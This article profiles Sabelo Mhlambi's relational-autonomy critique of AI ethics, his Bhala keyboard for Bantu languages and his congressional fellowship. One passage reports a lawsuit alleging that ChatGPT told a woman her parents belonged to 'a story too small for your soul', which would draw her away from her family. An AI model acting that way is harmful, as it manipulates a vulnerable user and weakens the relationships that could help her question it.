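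The loan decisions that Mhlambi mentioned to HAI show the difference. Suppose a trader in a town where no bank lends applies for credit through a phone app, reads the terms and agrees to share her payment records. The app lowers her score because she regularly sends money to relatives, which its foreign designers treat as a sign of financial strain. By the liberal test, the lender has done nothing wrong, since she understood the terms and was free to refuse. But she would have lost her business if she had refused, and the score penalises her for supporting the relatives who would help her if the business failed. Someone applying a relational test would count both facts against the lender and ask who decided that family support is a risk.

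Relational autonomy improves on the 2020 paper by making clear that the victim loses some of her ability to run her own life. It also gives a woman a better answer to men who accuse her of disturbing the community's harmony, because relationships can damage autonomy as well as support it, and a community that silences her damages hers.

The University of Cape Town article that criticises vague uses of Ubuntu makes an exception for work on autonomy, consent and privacy. A defender of liberalism could reply that Mhlambi's paper attacks a thin version of autonomy. Joseph Raz held that people need an adequate range of options to be autonomous, and the trader has no such range. The criticism is fairer to AI guidelines than to liberal philosophy as a whole, and its stated target is autonomy "as currently formalized in AI ethics". Paternalism is a more serious worry. If social conditions can undermine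 a choice that looks free, someone has to judge when they have done so, and the trader may object if a regulator bans the only lender in town.

*Fatal deception* applies relational autonomy to chatbots. It argues that they simulate connection without requiring effort or compromise, and so can displace family and friends. It describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT told her her parents belonged to "a story too small for your soul". Rules about informed consent would do little for someone in this position. If the allegation is true, the product was weakening the relationships that might have helped her question it.

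### The debt to Western philosophy

The closest published objection to this kind of argument concerns Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who also criticises Western rationalism and proposes a relational ethics for AI. *Against Relationality* (2023) argues that Birhane's method draws heavily on the Western sources she blames. It does not discuss Mhlambi, but the objection would apply to him too, since much of the work on relational autonomy comes from feminist philosophers in Europe, North America and Australia.

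*Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, an essay in the same journal, answers most of the objection. It reports that analytic theories of responsibility tend to assume that everyone involved has equal moral status, whereas Western technology disproportionately harms communities in the Global South. On this view, a theory should be judged by whether it reveals that inequality, and where the theory comes from doesn't settle the question. Mhlambi and Tiribelli's position is stronger than the objection suggests, because they openly combine Western and African sources and never claim that everything Western is mistaken. Bayrau and Chinganga, who support Birhane, open their essay with Mhlambi's remark that technology is "a window into the ethics and values of the powerful". That is a claim about power, and accepting it doesn't require giving up Western philosophy.

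But if Western feminists already had the theory, it is less obvious what Ubuntu contributes to it. In *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights* (2024), the philosopher Metz goes further and does not base human rights on autonomy. Drawing on African philosophy, he argues that human rights violations degrade our capacity for harmonious relationships, not our rational nature. His theory owes less to liberalism than the 2023 paper does. It also removes the danger that a community will declare someone "not a person", because people keep this capacity even when they behave badly.

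### Use of the work in 2025 and 2026

The Macerata record lists 54 citations of the 2023 paper in the academic database Scopus. Nemorin and Bonami (2026), in *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, cite it to support the claim that the inequalities in how companies make and use AI go back to colonisation. They defer discussion of labour, infrastructure and political economy, and concentrate on power, local control of data, and AI's ties to people and the Earth. That choice is understandable in a short paper, but Mhlambi had put political economy first in his seminar.

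*Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (Tiribelli, 2026) extends the argument from autonomy to personhood and identity. Tiribelli argues that initiatives promising AI "for people" or "for good" fall short of their own goals because they start from Western ideas of what a person is and so overlook harms to Indigenous peoples. Her argument is close to Mhlambi's in 2020, but draws on Indigenous thought more broadly instead of Ubuntu.

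Other researchers still draw on Mhlambi mainly for Ubuntu, including in *Understanding AI and power*, a study of AI practitioners. *Insidious by Design* (2026) uses his ethics to interpret stories written by language models, in which African characters tend to live for family sacrifice and communal duty while white characters have projects and careers. According to the paper, these stories show African social life through a Western individualist lens rather than describing African personhood. The distinction is subtle, because a character devoted to her community could also appear in a sympathetic account of Ubuntu. But the African characters lack a life of their own within their relationships, and relational autonomy explains why that matters better than Ubuntu's familiar saying does.

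## Company founder and congressional fellow, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, the month his Stanford fellowship began, Mhlambi launched a free spellchecker and a free Android keyboard for African languages under the name Bhala. The word means "write" in Ndebele, Zulu and Xhosa, according to *Empowering Africans Through Their Own Languages*, a designer's page about the app's rebranding. The spellchecker ran on a website, but the keyboard worked offline, which suited people who could not afford a constant connection, the same people he had wanted to reach with Ayanda.

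Bhala's keyboard replaced the phone's standard one in every app. It corrected spelling, completed half-typed words and suggested the next word. *Bantu language spellchecker, Android keyboard launched* lists six initial languages: Shona, Northern Ndebele, Swati, Xhosa, Zulu and Swahili. It gives them about 150 million speakers in southern Africa, but Swahili is mainly an East African language and probably accounts for most of that number. By April, Techzim's *African language keyboard Bhala adds WhatsApp stickers* (2021) also listed Setswana, and Sepedi and Sesotho followed. The notes to an audio interview, *Guest: Sabelo Mhlambi*, give a later total of ten languages, including English.

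Mhlambi wanted people to create more in their own languages. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he first thought of making an app for learning them but came to think a keyboard might be more powerful. He did not say why, but one likely reason is that a keyboard helps people who already speak a language whenever they type, while a learning app mostly serves those who don't yet know it. He said that after ten years in software he had found few tools "meant for us", and he thought the big companies saw no commercial value in African languages. At the launch, he also called the right to one's culture and language "a fundamental human right".

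### Why English tools struggle with Bantu languages

The simplest spellchecker compares each word with a list of correct ones. This works well enough for English, where a verb such as "love" has few forms and other words show who loves whom, and when. Bantu languages put much of this information inside the verb. *VerChol* (2026), a paper on splitting text into units for language models, gives the example of the Swahili word *ninawapenda*, "I love them". It consists of *ni* (I), *na* (present tense), *wa* (them), *pend* (love) and a final *a* that marks grammatical mood.

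Changing any of these parts produces a different word. If a verb could take ten subjects, five tenses and ten objects, it would have 500 forms, and suffixes would multiply that number. *Canonical and Surface Morphological Segmentation for Nguni Languages* (2021) gives the Zulu examples *-phinda* ("repeat"), *-phindisa* ("cause to repeat") and *-phindelela* ("repeat again and again"). A spellchecker with an ordinary word list would therefore mark many correct words as mistakes. Word prediction is also less accurate, because most of the long words appear rarely or never in the text a keyboard learns from. A better system has to learn how the parts fit together, but there is little digital text in Zulu and its close relatives.

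The difficulty varies by language. *An assessment of orthographic similarity measures for several African languages* (2016) found that Zulu, Xhosa, Ndebele and Shona are spelled similarly enough that developers could probably reuse techniques between them with little adaptation. Other Bantu languages differ in how much they join words together, and each may need new rules. Four of Bhala's first six languages belong to the similar group, and the Sotho and Tswana languages, which join words less, came later. Mhlambi said he began where he did because he speaks Zulu and Northern Ndebele and could check the quality himself.

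### Bhala and its rivals

Mhlambi said that Bhala outperformed a Zulu spellchecker from the University of Cape Town, which he said used three-letter sequences. Such a checker splits a word into overlapping pieces, so that *bhala* becomes *bha*, *hal* and *ala*, and then looks up how common each piece is in Zulu text. It can handle long words that do not appear in that text, but it will also accept a misspelling made of common pieces. Bhala's creators said that they used deep learning, which could in principle do better, but no published test compares the two.

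He also claimed to have beaten a checker from the University of KwaZulu-Natal. The two rival checkers may have been the same program. The University of Cape Town's *Corpus-driven isiZulu spellchecker launched* (2016) records that its team presented the tool at a KwaZulu-Natal event after receiving input from staff there. ITWeb reported Mhlambi's view that natural language processing (NLP) made Bhala "far superior" to some local checkers, but it expanded NLP as "neuro-linguistic programming", a self-help technique. ITWeb probably did not test the claim.

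Mhlambi also promoted his tools as free, in contrast to those of North-West University. This advantage has shrunk because SADiLaR's *Spelling checkers for South African languages* now offers free checkers for ten of the country's official languages, made with the Centre for Text Technology at North-West. But these checkers work only with Microsoft Office on Windows, so people typing on phones can't use them, and they do not cover Shona or Swahili.

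The most detailed reviews, from the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim, cover only Shona. *Bhala an Android keyboard designed for African languages* (2021), written after about a day's use, reported "fewer fights" than with Google's keyboard because Bhala's suggestions were more accurate. *African language app Bhala is looking to be more*, written after longer use, credited the app with improving the writer's Shona and understanding of its compound words. The April article criticized Google's keyboard for never recognizing such words.

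The praise was for the same feature that makes these languages hard for English tools. But it came from one site and covered one language, and the January reviewer admitted being unable to judge the others. The user reviews that ITWeb quoted were also warm. One described an 80-year-old mother who was fascinated by how "pure" Bhala's Zulu was. Younger users might not value that purity, because many people mix Zulu and English when they text, and a strict checker could mark the English as a mistake.

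By April 2021 Bhala had more than 10,000 users, according to Techzim, and had added a small set of African-themed stickers for WhatsApp. The designer's page gives a much larger figure, "tens of thousands of users each day", but the page is promotional and undated. Unlike Bantucracy, Bhala had at least one other person publicly associated with it, Njabulo Sandawana, its country director for Zimbabwe.

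### From keyboards to finance

Mhlambi paid for Bhala himself and told ITWeb that he was not in a rush to make money. He compared it with Grammarly, an English writing tool that he said had also funded itself and had made money only in its seventh or eighth year. The comparison is misleading, because Grammarly sold subscriptions from early on and received outside investment in its eighth year. Bhala was free, so it had no income from customers to support it while it grew. Mhlambi suggested translation software as a possible source of income.

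He promised that Bhala would never commercialise its users' data, which ruled out another source of income. A keyboard that works offline doesn't need to send users' typing to a server, which makes this promise easier to keep, but users still had to take it on trust. He was also wary of partnerships with the big keyboard makers because he feared that he "might end up selling" the company to one of them, as he thought many local start-ups had done.

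According to his TechCongress profile, Mhlambi founded an AI startup that was "Techstars'22 backed", which presumably means that it joined the accelerator Techstars in 2022. An accelerator invests in young companies and coaches their founders for a short period. Techstars (2024) says that its programmes last three months and come with $120,000, and that it chooses more than 700 companies a year. A place on one shows that some investors saw promise in a company, but not that the company found customers.

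The profile describes the startup's aim as "democratizing financial technology access in emerging markets". Elsewhere TechCongress calls it a fintech startup "building safer AI systems". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the company used AI to provide financial services. TechCongress does not name the company, describe a product, or identify the countries where the company works.

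It is unclear whether this was Bhala under a new plan or a separate company. The profile includes work as early as his anti-censorship software but leaves out Bhala, which would be a strange omission if the keyboard company were a different business. The label "Techstars'22" gives the year of the backing, so a company founded in 2021 would fit. But the profile describes the startup as what he founded "most recently", which suggests something newer. The later Berkman Klein Center profile describes Bhala only as a language company and does not mention finance or Techstars. The two businesses could have been combined, for instance in an app that answers questions about a loan in Shona, but no source describes such a product or explains why he turned to finance.

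The public record does not show whether either business still operates. When TechCongress announced its 2025 fellows, it wrote that Mhlambi "now leads" the fintech startup, and there is no later news of the company. He was still talking about the keyboard in March 2022, but no dated source after that reports on it.

### With the House Judiciary Committee

Mhlambi was one of TechCongress's 14 Congressional Innovation Fellows in 2025. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after working for a Democratic member of the House for six years, and *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that it has placed 140 experts. Fellows serve for about a year as policy advisers. TechCongress (2026) describes their work as writing letters and memos, doing research, and helping to staff hearings and meetings. In the 2026 programme, fellows trained for three weeks and then interviewed for places in congressional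 offices.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists Mhlambi with the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, which in 2025 meant the Democrats, the party with less power to change the law. He worked for two subcommittees, one on intellectual property and one on antitrust. Intellectual property law includes rules on who may copy and sell creative work. Antitrust law restrains companies that dominate a market, and courts can use it to break them up. The antitrust work was close to his argument at Stanford in 2022, when he asked whether to break up the large technology corporations.

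The majority party controls a committee's agenda, so minority staff usually have little prospect of passing a bill. Crystal Grant, who joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office as a fellow in 2020, when Democrats were the Senate minority, therefore concentrated on oversight. In an account for TechCongress, Grant recalled working on three bills, none of which were introduced, and learning that a single letter from members of Congress can be enough to end an improper practice. Fellows can have more influence when they work for the majority. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits earlier fellows with helping to draft the House antitrust subcommittee's report on tech monopolies, published in 2020 under a Democratic majority.

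No source credits Mhlambi with a bill, hearing, letter or report. This is weak evidence about how much he did, because staff work normally appears under a member's name.

His profile describes him as working to get the most social benefit from large language models while addressing bias and the risks of "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications". The last concern, that a model could help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, is new for him. His earlier work dealt with harms that companies and governments were already doing to marginalised people, and none of his main works discusses weapons. The profile also repeats his wish for underrepresented groups to take part in developing AI as well as share in its benefits.

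These aims can conflict. Developers try to limit the weapons risk by restricting a model's answers or who can get a copy of it, while Mhlambi had long argued for giving people in poorer regions more access and control. If anyone can download a model, a programmer in Harare can adapt it to Shona, but the developer cannot take it back if someone else misuses it. There is no record of how Mhlambi would balance the two aims, and his two subcommittee portfolios would not have required him to.

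### After the fellowship

Mhlambi's 2025 fellowship with the Judiciary Committee's minority staff has ended, and no public source lists a later position. In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* named five members of his cohort who were moving into full-time jobs in Congress, and he was not among them. The announcement covered only congressional jobs, so he may have taken a policy post elsewhere or returned to his company.
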